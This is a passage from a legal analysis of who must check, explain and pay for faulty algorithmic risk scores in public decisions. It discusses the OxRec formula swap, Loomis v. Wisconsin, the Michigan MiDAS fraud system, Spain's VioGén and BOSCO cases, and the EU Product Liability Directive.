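Judges and prosecutors saw the percentage and the band in an appendix to the report, and had no practical way to notice that the score came from the wrong formula. A defence lawyer who had her client's thirteen answers could have recalculated the score from the published paper, and if her client was a suspect, she would have got a different figure. But she had little reason to try, given the tool's scientific reputation.

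The Inspectorate, an outside body, eventually found the fault because it had the power to demand the code and employed staff who could read it. It had begun supervising algorithms only in 2025, and this was its first investigation of them.

### Who had to look

Being able to find a fault is different from having a duty to look for it. On the reasoning in *Bridges*, that duty belonged to the probation organisations, which chose the tool, made it compulsory and built it into their own system. They could not have met that duty by pointing to Oxford's reputation.

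How much checking the agencies had to do is less certain, and under English law the answer would probably have changed over time. In 2018 they could cite a study of more than 15,000 Dutch offenders as evidence for the model. Under *Tameside*, a judge would hesitate to say that no reasonable agency could have been satisfied with that evidence. The study would be a weaker defence of the software, which it did not test. Checking the software's arithmetic would have taken a few days' work, and the results went into tens of thousands of reports a year. An agency would find it hard to explain why it had not done this, though the *Plantagenet Alliance* test gives agencies enough latitude that it might still win.

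In July 2025 the Inspectorate told the organisations' directors of its first findings, so from then on the question was what they did with that knowledge rather than what they should have found out. The ministry had also been informed by the middle of that year, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (2026). Staff kept using OxRec for another seven months, until the day the Inspectorate's report came out. At the usual rate, they would have made about 25,000 more assessments in that time, some of them after the swapped formulas were repaired in the autumn.

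The state secretary explained that a pause affected many people's daily work and required new working arrangements, and that it could not responsibly have happened earlier. Preparing officers to work without a tool they had used for seven years may well have taken time, but telling the judges and prosecutors who were reading the scores that the software was faulty would have taken much less. The ministry's letter says the organisations coordinated the pause with the courts, the prosecution service and the prison service, but not when they first told them about the errors.

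The Inspectorate found that European data-protection law also required the organisations to write a data protection impact assessment for all four risk tools. Such an assessment describes the risks of using personal data and the measures against them. The organisations had written one for the advisory process as a whole, but it did not mention algorithms. An assessment covering OxRec would have required someone to describe how the tool worked and who looked after it. It might not have revealed the swap, since its author could have copied the correct formulas from the paper without opening the program. The Inspectorate and the probation organisations disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies to OxRec.

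The officer has a smaller duty, which is to find out about the person in front of her. Nobody can expect her to test software she cannot open. The ministry seems to accept this. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), an internal note that recommended sending the reply to parliament, gives two reasons for wanting OxRec used responsibly: making advice reliable and sparing probation workers from answering for the tool's use. The second aim is fair to the officers as long as somebody else answers, but none of the three boards of directors that shared the tool had made anyone responsible for maintaining it.

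A parole board that receives the officer's report stands between the two. Under *Tameside*, an English board would not have to audit an agency's code, and a court would probably let it assume that the agency had done its job. But the board could ask the agency when someone last validated the tool on people like this prisoner, and whether anyone has tested the software against the published formula. It can ask both questions in one letter and use the answers in every later case in which it sees a score. If the agency replies that it does not know, the board can no longer say that it had no reason to doubt the score.

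## What the affected person may see and contest

A parole board can ask the probation agency whether anyone has tested the tool behind a risk score. The prisoner usually has only his refusal letter, yet he is the one who would have to take the board to court. If the supplier keeps the inputs and weights secret, he cannot tell whether the score included somebody else's conviction, gave his age too much weight or came from the wrong formula, so he doesn't know which duty to accuse anyone of breaking. The official often can't help him, because she sees only the result too. OxRec's formula was public, but other developers treat theirs as a trade secret.

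### Eric Loomis's three arguments

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) is the best-known ruling on a secret risk score. Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, a tool that the company Northpointe had designed to help corrections staff decide on placement, supervision and treatment. Loomis scored high on all three scales, which covered pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The judge told him that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation, citing the risk tools, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, and sentenced him to a total of eleven years, six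 of them in confinement.

Loomis argued that using the scores had violated due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment by the state, in three ways:

1. He had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, but he could not check the scores because Northpointe kept the weights secret.
2. He had a right to an individual sentence, but the scores described a group of people with similar histories.
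3. The tool took his sex into account.

On accuracy, the court replied that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the COMPAS report, including one recording that he had been arrested 12 times. It added that he had the same pages as the judge and could argue that other facts showed the scores to be wrong. This answers only part of his complaint. If COMPAS gave each arrest twice the weight it should have, Loomis could confirm that the number 12 was right and still have no way to find the mistake.

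The court agreed that a score can identify a group of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk person, so a sentence based on the score alone might be unconstitutional. But the score gave the judge fuller information when used as one factor among several. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases.

Nobody in court knew much about how the tool used sex. Loomis said that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it compared each person with others of the same sex. The court did not settle which was true, but it accepted that using sex made the tool more accurate. It reasoned that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both. It also found that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex.

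Loomis lost, but the court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A score may help a judge decide whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, as long as it is not the deciding factor. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

### Whether a warning is enough

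The court also required a written warning in every sentencing report that includes COMPAS scores. The report must tell the judge that:

- Northpointe has refused to disclose how the tool weighs the factors;
- the scores describe groups, not individuals;
- some studies have asked whether the tool labels a disproportionate number of minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
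- Northpointe developed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

The court expected these warnings to help judges decide how much weight to give a score. But a judge can't learn from them whether this defendant's score is too high or too low, or by how much. If a Black defendant scores 8 out of 10, a judge who takes the third warning seriously doesn't know whether to read the 8 as a 7, read it as a 4 or ignore it. The text is the same in every report, so it can't help her tell a reliable score from an unreliable one. It also won't change the mind of a judge who follows the tool to avoid blame.

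The warnings are probably more useful to people other than the judge. A defence lawyer can quote them. They also give the state a reason to run the missing validation study, because the court said the warning could be removed or changed once there were results.

The rule against determinative scores is hard to enforce. At a later hearing, the judge said he would have passed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court concluded that he had given the scores "little or no weight". He may well have been right, but he had cited the scores aloud when he ruled out probation, and nobody can test his recollection. The rule works worst in close cases. Suppose the other facts would justify either probation or prison, and a high score leads a judge to choose prison. The judge can truthfully list facts that independently support prison, so the sentence would survive an appeal even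 though the score decided it.

Two justices who agreed with the result saw some of these problems. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted each judge to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works but got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court refused it over her dissent. *Algorithmic Injustice*, an article in a University of North Carolina law journal, argues that the court failed to protect due process. Abrahamson's account supports that view, because a trial judge given a page of warnings is unlikely to understand the tool better than the state's highest court did.

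### Numbers that public bodies could not defend

A federal judge in Texas was less tolerant of secrecy when teachers' jobs were at stake. In 2011, Houston's school district licensed the EVAAS program from the SAS Institute. According to Courthouse News, it rated teachers by comparing their students' test results with the statewide average for the same grade or course. The district used these ratings much as it would a risk score, though they measured past work. Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*, reports that such measures made up a significant part of teachers' evaluations until 2016, and that the district could dismiss teachers over the results. SAS refused to show the algorithm to the teachers or even to the district, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*.

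The teachers' union sued, and Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas ruled on its due process claim in *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). Smith found that teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. He wrote that if a public body makes high-stakes job decisions with secret algorithms incompatible with due process, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy. Two education blogs quote the main passages of the ruling, Ravitch's in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (2017) and Curmudgucation in *Houston Court Throws Out VAM* (2017).

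That remedy lets the company keep its secret but stops the public body from using it against anyone. The burden falls on the public body, which chose the product. But Smith had only allowed the claim to continue, and the parties settled in October 2017, so no higher court reviewed his reasoning. According to the AFT, the union's national organisation, the district agreed to restrict its use of such measures, set up a panel to advise on teacher evaluation, and pay $237,000 towards legal costs.

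The two rulings are closer than their results suggest. Loomis's judge could cite a criminal record and a serious crime, whereas in Houston the score from a secret formula was a large part of the evaluation. If Loomis's judge had relied on the scores as heavily, he would have exceeded the limits set by the Wisconsin court. On this reasoning, a secret formula is acceptable only if the score has little influence on the decision. A public body that wants to keep the formula secret therefore has a reason to tell the court that the score hardly mattered, and the person affected can seldom prove otherwise.

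*K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal case from Idaho, shows what people can prove once they have the formula. The state used a formula to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. When budgets fell, the notices did not properly explain why. The state at first called the formula a trade secret, but the participants obtained it through their lawsuit. The state had thrown away about two thirds of the records it had meant to build the formula on, because those records contained errors or made no sense. Judge B. Lynn Winmill held that the tool produced arbitrary budgets and so violated due process. Unlike the Houston teachers, whose claim rested on what they could not see, the Idaho participants won largely because of what they could show about the formula and its data.

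### Explaining a score in EU law

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment was made, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment. An Austrian court ruled that the agency owed her a proper explanation, but she had to sue again to get it.

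The Vienna court in the second case appointed an expert to say what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed the data about CK, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

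The EU court, by contrast, held that a person subject to an automated decision can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet that standard. The court suggested that the company might satisfy the duty by telling CK how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

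OxRec's published Dutch formula can show a prisoner how much one recorded fact affects his score. A prisoner with a recorded drug problem and a 52% risk of any new offence would have scored about 36% without that record, which would have made him "medium" instead of "high" risk. If the record is out of date, he knows it is worth disputing.

He could not use the answer to check the software. A program with the wrong formula would use the same formula to calculate the alternative, so the explanation would match the faulty score. The words "actually applied" help because they oblige the company to describe what it really did, and the court also told Dun & Bradstreet to explain any gap between CK's two results. But somebody still has to verify the description, and that requires information closer to the expert's list.

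A company that claims this information is too secret to share must give the material to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law normally refused access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the EU court held that EU law does not allow such a general rule.

This right comes from the GDPR, so a benefit claimant may have it if the score counts as an automated decision under SCHUFA, but a prisoner refused parole generally does not.

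### The source code of a benefits program

The EU court found a formula alone insufficient for CK because she might not understand it. Spain's supreme court has held that a plain description can also be insufficient, because nobody can check it. The Spanish case concerned BOSCO, a government program that determines whether a household qualifies for a 35% or 50% discount on its electricity bill. BOSCO applies criteria set by law, so it isn't a risk score. An electricity company enters the applicant's details, and the program reports whether the applicant qualifies. It normally gives no reasons, and the company has to follow the result.

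In September 2018, Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public institutions, asked for the program's source code. Civio said it had found errors, including wrongful refusals of widows. The ministry eventually released a functional description and a set of test cases but not the code, and two lower courts upheld the refusal. The Tribunal Supremo ruled for Civio in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), reasoning that a functional description could not show exactly whether the code matched the legal criteria. An error in an automatic system is also repeated across many cases, and applicants who receive no reasons will struggle to detect it.

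OxRec supports that reasoning, because anyone who relied on its published description would have concluded that the Dutch software was correct.

The Spanish government argued that it owned the copyright in the program's source code, and that disclosing the code would help hackers reach sensitive data, such as whether an applicant was a victim of domestic violence. The Tribunal Supremo accepted that the copyright existed but gave it little weight, because the state had written the program to perform a public task, not to compete in a market. The ministry could also impose conditions, such as a duty of confidentiality or a ban on reusing the code. The government's experts had said that disclosure makes the weaknesses of any program more serious. The judges replied that if this were enough to justify refusal, nobody could ever obtain source code. Outside scrutiny can also expose weaknesses early,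 and Spain had already published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.

Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* calls the ruling a key precedent. The ruling is less certain to help against a private supplier, which competes in a market and has a stronger claim to protection.

### Which fault each kind of access reveals

A person might receive any of four kinds of information about a risk score, and each would reveal some faults but not others. Lawyers and campaigners often ask for "transparency" without distinguishing among them.

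| What the person sees | A fault it would reveal | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: the answers about him | Another man's conviction on his record | A weight that is too high |
| Reasons: which facts changed his score, and by how much | A high score that rests on an outdated drug record | Software that applies the wrong formula and explains itself with the same formula |
| Code, with the formula it should follow | The swapped formulas in the Dutch version of OxRec | A correctly programmed formula that predicts badly |
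| Validation results | Percentages that are too high for people like him | A mistake in his own answers |

Loomis could see only the inputs, CK was entitled to reasons, and Civio won access to the code. None of these would have exposed the fault in the invented parole case, where the inputs are right and the software may be working as designed. Only a validation study can show that the prisoner's 52% is too high. Such a study is also the easiest thing for a public body to disclose, since it can leave out the weights, the code and anything that identifies a person. Wisconsin could not have given Loomis a validation study for its own population because none existed.

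### Trade secrets, gaming and partial disclosure

Suppliers have an interest in keeping their code and exact weights secret. A company may spend years collecting records and estimating the weights, and a competitor who obtained them could sell much the same tool for less. If every public customer demanded that code and weights be published, some companies might stop developing tools for the public sector. These concerns give little reason to withhold a person's own answers, a short explanation of their result or a validation study.

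Another argument for secrecy is that people will game a model they understand. If a welfare agency announces that it investigates claims above €2,000, a dishonest claimant will ask for €1,990. The argument is much weaker for a tool like COMPAS, which relies largely on criminal history. Loomis could not have changed his 12 arrests by learning how much each one counted. Officials can game a model too. An officer who knows that volunteering counts as work might record an afternoon's help at a church to bring a prisoner's score below 50%. Hiding the weights makes such gaming harder, but it also makes her less likely to notice a score that makes no sense.

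Courts can order something between full publication and total secrecy. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a court or regulator may inspect the secret material and decide what the person receives. This protects the company well, but a judge reading code alone is unlikely to notice a swapped formula, and the person cannot respond to material they haven't seen. Using an expert, as the Vienna court did, helps with detecting errors. The conditions suggested in the BOSCO case do more to help the person respond, because the person's own side sees the code under a duty of confidentiality. EU law already has a similar arrangement for lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, in which the judge may restrict access to a small group that includes at least one person from each side and their lawyers.

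Confidentiality can keep people from learning about a fault that affects them. Suppose the prisoner's expert signs a confidentiality undertaking, reads the code and finds that the software uses the wrong formula. The prisoner can have his score corrected, but the undertaking might stop the expert from warning the tens of thousands of other people the software has scored. A judge can prevent this by keeping the code and weights confidential while leaving the expert free to report any fault in them.

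## Who pays when the score was wrong

If the prisoner's expert finds a fault in his risk score, a court can quash the refusal and the parole board can decide again. That does not compensate him for the months already spent in prison. To get money, he needs a legal ground for suing a particular defendant and must usually prove that the mistake caused his loss. When a score is too low, someone the released man attacked, or that person's family, may seek damages. The developer, the supplier, the public body and the official can each raise different defences.

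### The developer: is a formula a product?

New Jersey largely replaced money bail in January 2017. Its judges now consider the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the tool from the Dane County trial. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed the PSA. On 5 April 2017, state police arrested Jules Black for possessing a firearm as a convicted felon. A court released him the next day, allegedly because he had a low score. Three days later he allegedly murdered Christian Rodgers, who was 26. Rodgers's mother, June, sued the foundation.

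She relied on the New Jersey Products Liability Act, which imposes strict liability, meaning that a claimant must prove that a product was defective and caused harm, but not that its maker was careless. She argued that the PSA was defective because it left out risk indicators such as firearm possession and sex crimes.

In *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of Rodgers's claim. The Act does not define "product", so the judges used the definition in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. It covers tangible goods distributed commercially, and other things, such as electricity, that are distributed and used in a similar way. The PSA did not qualify because the foundation did not distribute it commercially, a point Rodgers did not contest on appeal. The judges also held that a formula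 for estimating risk is not like a tangible good because it provides information and recommendations, and that strict liability for spreading ideas would raise serious free-speech concerns.

The ruling is not a binding precedent. Part of it would not help a company that charges for its tool, though such a company could still argue that a score is only information. The courts did not decide whether the foundation had been careless, because Rodgers did not dispute that her other claims depended on the product claim.

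In *Rodgers v. Laura and John Arnold Foundation*, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey had also dismissed the case because the plaintiff had not plausibly alleged proximate cause, meaning a link between the defect and the harm close enough to justify liability. New Jersey law requires judges to consider many facts besides the score and lets them reject the recommendation. The court saw this discretion as an obstacle to showing proximate cause in every case. The foundation's own announcement, Arnold Ventures' *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (2019), quotes the trial judge's statement that the PSA "merely informs" a decision.

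If that reasoning is right, it would protect the developer of almost any advisory tool, however faulty, because an official can always reject advice. The appeals court did not rule on that reasoning. Another federal judge, in Michigan, took a different view of cases where someone else makes the final decision.

### The supplier: Michigan's fraud software

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to detect benefit fraud. MiDAS applied rules rather than giving people risk scores, but the lawsuits over it tested whether a public body's suppliers can owe damages for a decision made in the state's name.

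A typical case started when the software compared someone's benefits with their quarterly earnings. Suppose a woman received benefits in January and earned $1,300 in a new job in March. MiDAS divided the $1,300 by the 13 weeks of the quarter and attributed $100 to every week, including those in January when she had no job. It then sent her a questionnaire. If she did not reply, or chose certain multiple-choice answers, it issued a finding of fraud. Until the agency switched this feature off in August 2015, MiDAS could do this without any employee considering the case, and she would get a human decision only if she protested.

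In *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, Carr (2024) reports that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people and had an error rate of up to 93%. The state seized tax refunds and took money from wages. Some people lost their homes or went bankrupt.

Patti Jo Cahoo and others sued agency staff and three contractors in federal court in March 2017. By 2021, two contractors were still defending the case. CSG Government Solutions had advised the agency and managed the project, and FAST Enterprises had built the system. Both said the state had made the decisions. In March 2021, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused to dismiss the claims against them in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*.

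On causation, Judge David Lawson asked whether the harm would have happened without CSG's conduct, and whether the state's reaction to that conduct was foreseeable. CSG had helped to write the specification, which required software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". It had also recommended spreading earnings over a quarter when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible figures. The agency had hired CSG for its expert advice, so it was foreseeable that the agency would follow it. The agency ignored CSG's suggestion of clearer wording for the questionnaire, but that did not free CSG from the rest of the claim.

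Lawson relied on *Warner v. Orange County Department of Probation*, an earlier appeals case from New York. A probation department had recommended that a judge send a man to Alcoholics Anonymous, whose meetings had religious content. The judge made the final decision, but the department could still be liable for violating the man's religious freedom, because judges naturally adopt such recommendations without investigating the programme themselves.

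*Warner* is hard to reconcile with the trial judge's view in *Rodgers*. The cases differ, since New Jersey's judges had to weigh the score against other evidence, while the judge in *Warner* had little reason to research treatment programmes. But that difference depends on how officials behave in practice. A supplier that knows officials nearly always follow its tool can hardly call their next decision unforeseeable.

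FAST had a better argument than CSG, because it may have had little control over the agency's policies. But it had promised in its contract that the forms would meet federal and state legal requirements for delivery, and it had told the state that the system would comply with all applicable law. Lawson left a jury to decide how large a role FAST had played. He also rejected FAST's defence that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. Michigan law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims, and a computer program is not a representative.

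The companies also argued that the constitutional right to due process binds only the government. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan held that they could be sued as "state actors" because their employees worked beside state staff, used state email addresses and answered to a state manager. The court noted that a government contract alone would not be enough, so a supplier that licenses a finished risk tool and hosts it from another city would be harder to sue on this ground.

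No jury decided the case. *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* (Muyskens, 2024) reported that the plaintiffs dropped their claims against the contractors that January. The case shows that a supplier may have to defend itself for years over a public decision, but it did not establish that either company owed damages.

### When software acts as the employer's agent

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns private employment, but it offers another way to sue a supplier. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and received only rejections. One arrived at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination. Workday replied that its customers made the hiring decisions.

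In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco let the claim continue. American employment discrimination statutes cover an employer's agents, and she found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had given Workday a traditional part of their job, rejecting some applicants and advancing others. She rejected his alternative argument that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for people aged 40 and over to join the age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

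The agency argument resembles a complaint of unlawful delegation, but it can make the supplier a defendant rather than invalidate the public decision. It depends on statutes that mention agents, so it would not automatically help a prisoner or a benefit claimant. It would also be harder to use against a supplier whose tool only displays a score that officials consider with other evidence.

### The state: a killing after a "not appreciated" score

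In the early hours of 17 September 2016, Stefany González Escarramán took a medical report of an assault to a post of the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's national police forces, and asked for a protection order against her husband. An officer assessed her in VioGén, the Interior Ministry's system for estimating whether a woman will suffer further violence from a partner. The result was "not appreciated", the lowest of five levels, just below "low". A court refused the order the same day. About a month later, her husband killed her.

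In this case, according to Estévez Mendoza in *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres* ("Artificial intelligence and violence against women"), an officer fills in a questionnaire with 39 indicators, the software assigns a risk level, and the officer may raise it but not lower it. The police reassess a case rated "low" every 60 days, but a case rated "not appreciated" becomes inactive, and in practice a year may pass before anyone looks at it again.

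The judge who refused the order cited the VioGén result, the spouses' conflicting accounts, the medical reports both had supposedly produced, and the husband's lack of a criminal record. In fact, the husband had produced no medical report, and he apparently had a record in the Dominican Republic. Stefany had previously made a complaint and withdrawn it, and she said that he had forced her to have sex. The file did not show that the police had properly investigated these matters.

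The ministry rejected her family's claim for compensation. On 30 September 2020, Spain's National Court (the Audiencia Nacional) overturned that refusal and ordered the ministry to pay €180,000, with €20,000 for each of her parents and €70,000 for each of her two children.

The ministry had to pay even though a judge had ruled on the protection order and the husband had committed the killing. Under Spanish law, a public body must compensate people for harm that results from its services and that they have no duty to bear. A third party's act can break the causal link between the service and the harm if it is serious enough. But the family complained that the police had failed to protect Stefany from this kind of act, so the husband's crime could hardly excuse them.

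The family also did not have to prove which part of the assessment had failed. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez (2023), in *Sistemas algorítmicos y prevención de la violencia contra las mujeres* ("Algorithmic systems and the prevention of violence against women"), point out that nobody outside the ministry could tell whether the formula had also been wrong, because its weights were secret. That uncertainty did not affect the result, because the ministry ran both the tool and the police service that used it. If a private company had supplied the formula, the ministry would still have been the natural defendant, because it had given its police the tool.

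The same article describes the case of Itziar Prats, whose two daughters were killed by their father after VioGén had rated the risk low. In 2021, Spain's Council of State, which advises the government, found a chain of errors by the software, the police and the courts, including police use of an outdated version of the tool. The state compensated her without first dividing the blame among the three.

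Officers seldom raise the level. The Spanish foundation Eticas reported in a 2022 external audit that they kept the automatic result in about 95% of cases. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez conclude that the system works in practice as if it were fully automated. The agreement rate alone cannot prove that, but in Stefany's case the police had evidence that should have led them to raise the level.

The ministry has since changed the tool. In 2019 it added a scale for the risk of a killing, because the factors associated with killings differ from those associated with less serious violence. VioGén 2, introduced in January 2025, dropped the level "not appreciated", so the lowest result is now "low". This reduces the danger that a case will be closed because of a low score, but it doesn't ensure that officers look for witnesses.

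### Michigan pays, years later

The state of Michigan was harder to sue than the Spanish state. Section 1983, the federal statute that Cahoo used, allows claims for damages against people who violate constitutional rights while acting for a state, but not against the state itself. Grant Bauserman and two others therefore sued the agency in state court under Michigan's constitution.

Workers wrongly accused of unemployment fraud won a ruling in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The court decided by four votes to three that people can claim damages from the state for violations of its constitution, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). The Institute for Justice's *Michigan* describes two exceptions. A claim fails if the constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing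 the right, or if another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. The state cannot use governmental immunity as a defence to such a claim.

The ruling does not apply in other states or under the federal constitution. A few weeks earlier, the US Supreme Court had moved the other way, nearly ending people's ability to claim damages directly under the US Constitution without permission from Congress (Federalist Society, *State Court Docket Watch*, 2022).

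In October 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million. A court gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Carr estimates that the settlement covered about 3,000 people, which averages roughly $6,700 each before any legal costs. The state had separately repaid money it had wrongly taken. Only about one in 13 of those wrongly accused shared in the settlement for the wider damage, and they had waited almost nine years.

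An earlier case had changed the agency's conduct more quickly. WKAR's *Michigan settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud cases* (2017) reports that the United Auto Workers union and others settled a federal suit. According to the state, the agreement made permanent the practices it had adopted after stopping automated findings.

### The official: immunity and discipline

American judges have absolute immunity from damages for their rulings, so June Rodgers could not have recovered anything from the judge who released Black. Federal appeals courts have given parole board members similar protection when they grant or refuse parole. *Martinez v. California* (1980) concerned a parolee who murdered a 15-year-old girl five months after his release. The US Supreme Court upheld a state law protecting the officials who had released him. It also rejected the family's federal claim, partly because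 the killing was too remote from the parole decision.

Other American officials usually have qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established. The last two agency supervisors in the MiDAS case, Sharon Moffett-Massey and Stephen Geskey, won on this defence. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, as published by FindLaw, the regional federal appeals court reversed Lawson's decision to let a jury hear the claims against them.

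The majority agreed that the program was hard to defend as policy. But by June 2023 only four plaintiffs remained, because Lawson had refused to let them represent everyone else. None of the four had ongoing benefits cut off. The agency had sent each of them notices, allowed 30 days to protest, and taken their money only months or years later. No earlier case had clearly established that such notices were inadequate. The majority said it would have ruled the same way if employees had done all the work by hand.

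The dissenting judge thought that the harm occurred when MiDAS found people guilty and imposed penalties, and that many learned of this only when the state took their tax refunds. Her view better fits the practical effect of a fraud finding. Even on her view, a jury would have had to decide what each supervisor had personally done. Geskey testified that he had advised against the automated fraud rules and that his advice was not followed. An official who objected to a tool may therefore spend years as a defendant even when colleagues who said nothing leave the case early.

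The argument for immunity is that without it, officials might decide every doubtful case in whichever way was less likely to get them sued. A parole officer who had to pay if a released man reoffended, but not if a harmless man stayed in prison, would have a strong reason to follow every high score. Immunity makes most sense if the public body pays instead, because otherwise the injured person bears the loss.

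In Spain, the injured person claims compensation from the public body, which must then seek repayment from an official who acted deliberately or with gross negligence. For lesser faults, the employer can use training, reassignment or discipline. When disciplining staff, it can treat an officer who ignored a medical report differently from one who trusted a formula she could not check. But an employer that issued a bad tool has a reason to blame the officer who used it, so someone independent should investigate serious cases.

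### What the new EU directive covers

The European Union has changed the rule that defeated June Rodgers, at least for some kinds of harm. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. A claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the harm, the claimant need only show that it is likely. The court must then presume it unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

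Suppliers can still argue that a score is information. In *Krone* (2021), under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing dangerous health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The article had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The new directive also excludes information from its definition of a product. On that basis, it probably doesn't cover a formula in a scientific journal, but it does cover a program that uses the formula to calculate people's risk. The swapped formulas in the Dutch OxRec software would be easier to call a defect than a correctly programmed formula that predicts poorly.

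More importantly, the directive limits compensation to death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that people do not use only for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or the loss of liberty as such. Someone injured by a violent man who was released after software wrongly labelled him "low" may therefore have a claim. A harmless man who spends another year in prison because the software wrongly labelled him "high" has no claim for the year itself, though he might have one if he developed diagnosed depression. People who lose benefits, like most of those accused in Michigan, would also have to seek compensation under other laws.

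Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability does not shrink or disappear because someone else's act or omission also contributed to the damage, so a supplier would not escape liability merely because an officer could have rejected the score. The claimant must still show that the defect contributed to the harm. The claim would fail if the officer never looked at the score or would have recommended release anyway.

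A tool that a public body writes for its own use may fall outside the directive, which covers only commercial activity. People can still bring claims under national rules on state liability. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people prove fault-based claims involving AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### How contracts move the cost

The defendant who pays the injured person may not bear the final cost, because another party may have promised by contract to cover certain losses. This promise is called an indemnity, and the contract may cap the amount owed under it. Suppose an agency pays a supplier €500,000 a year, and the supplier agrees to indemnify it for software faults, up to one year's fees. If a fault leads to €3 million in compensation, the agency pays the claimants, recovers €500,000 from the supplier and bears the remaining €2.5 million.

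A contract may also require the agency to indemnify the supplier against claims over the agency's decisions, or to promise that officials will not rely on the score alone. If officials then rely on it alone, the supplier can accuse the agency of breaking the contract.

These terms bind only the parties who agreed to them. The prisoner never signed the contract, so the cap does not by itself limit what he can claim from the supplier. The new EU directive expressly prevents manufacturers from using contracts to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person. Contract terms can also help a claimant. In Michigan, FAST's promises about legal compliance helped show that it shared responsibility for the system.

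Capping liability can be reasonable. A small company that earns €500,000 a year from a tool cannot safely accept unlimited liability for 40,000 decisions, and would either raise its price or leave the market. But a low cap gives the company less reason to find faults. If thorough testing would cost €800,000, the company saves money by skipping the tests and paying the full cap, unless it fears for its reputation. An agency that accepts the cap should budget for its own tests, since it has agreed to bear most of the loss.

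### Does sharing the blame leave nobody liable?

*Rodgers* comes closest to supporting the claim that nobody pays when many people contribute to a harm. The foundation won, the judge was immune, and the state officials June Rodgers also sued left the case. But she lost on appeal because the PSA was not a product, and she would have lost for that reason even if the foundation had acted alone. The Michigan supervisors escaped liability because no earlier case had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful, not because there were too many defendants.

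The Spanish cases count against the claim. The police, the software, a judge and a murderer all contributed to Stefany's death, and the ministry still paid. Michigan paid too, although consultants and programmers had helped design its system. Lawson held that a defendant does not escape liability merely because it was one of several contributors. European data-protection law goes further. If several organisations are responsible for harm from the same unlawful use of data, each must compensate the person in full and can then recover the others' shares.

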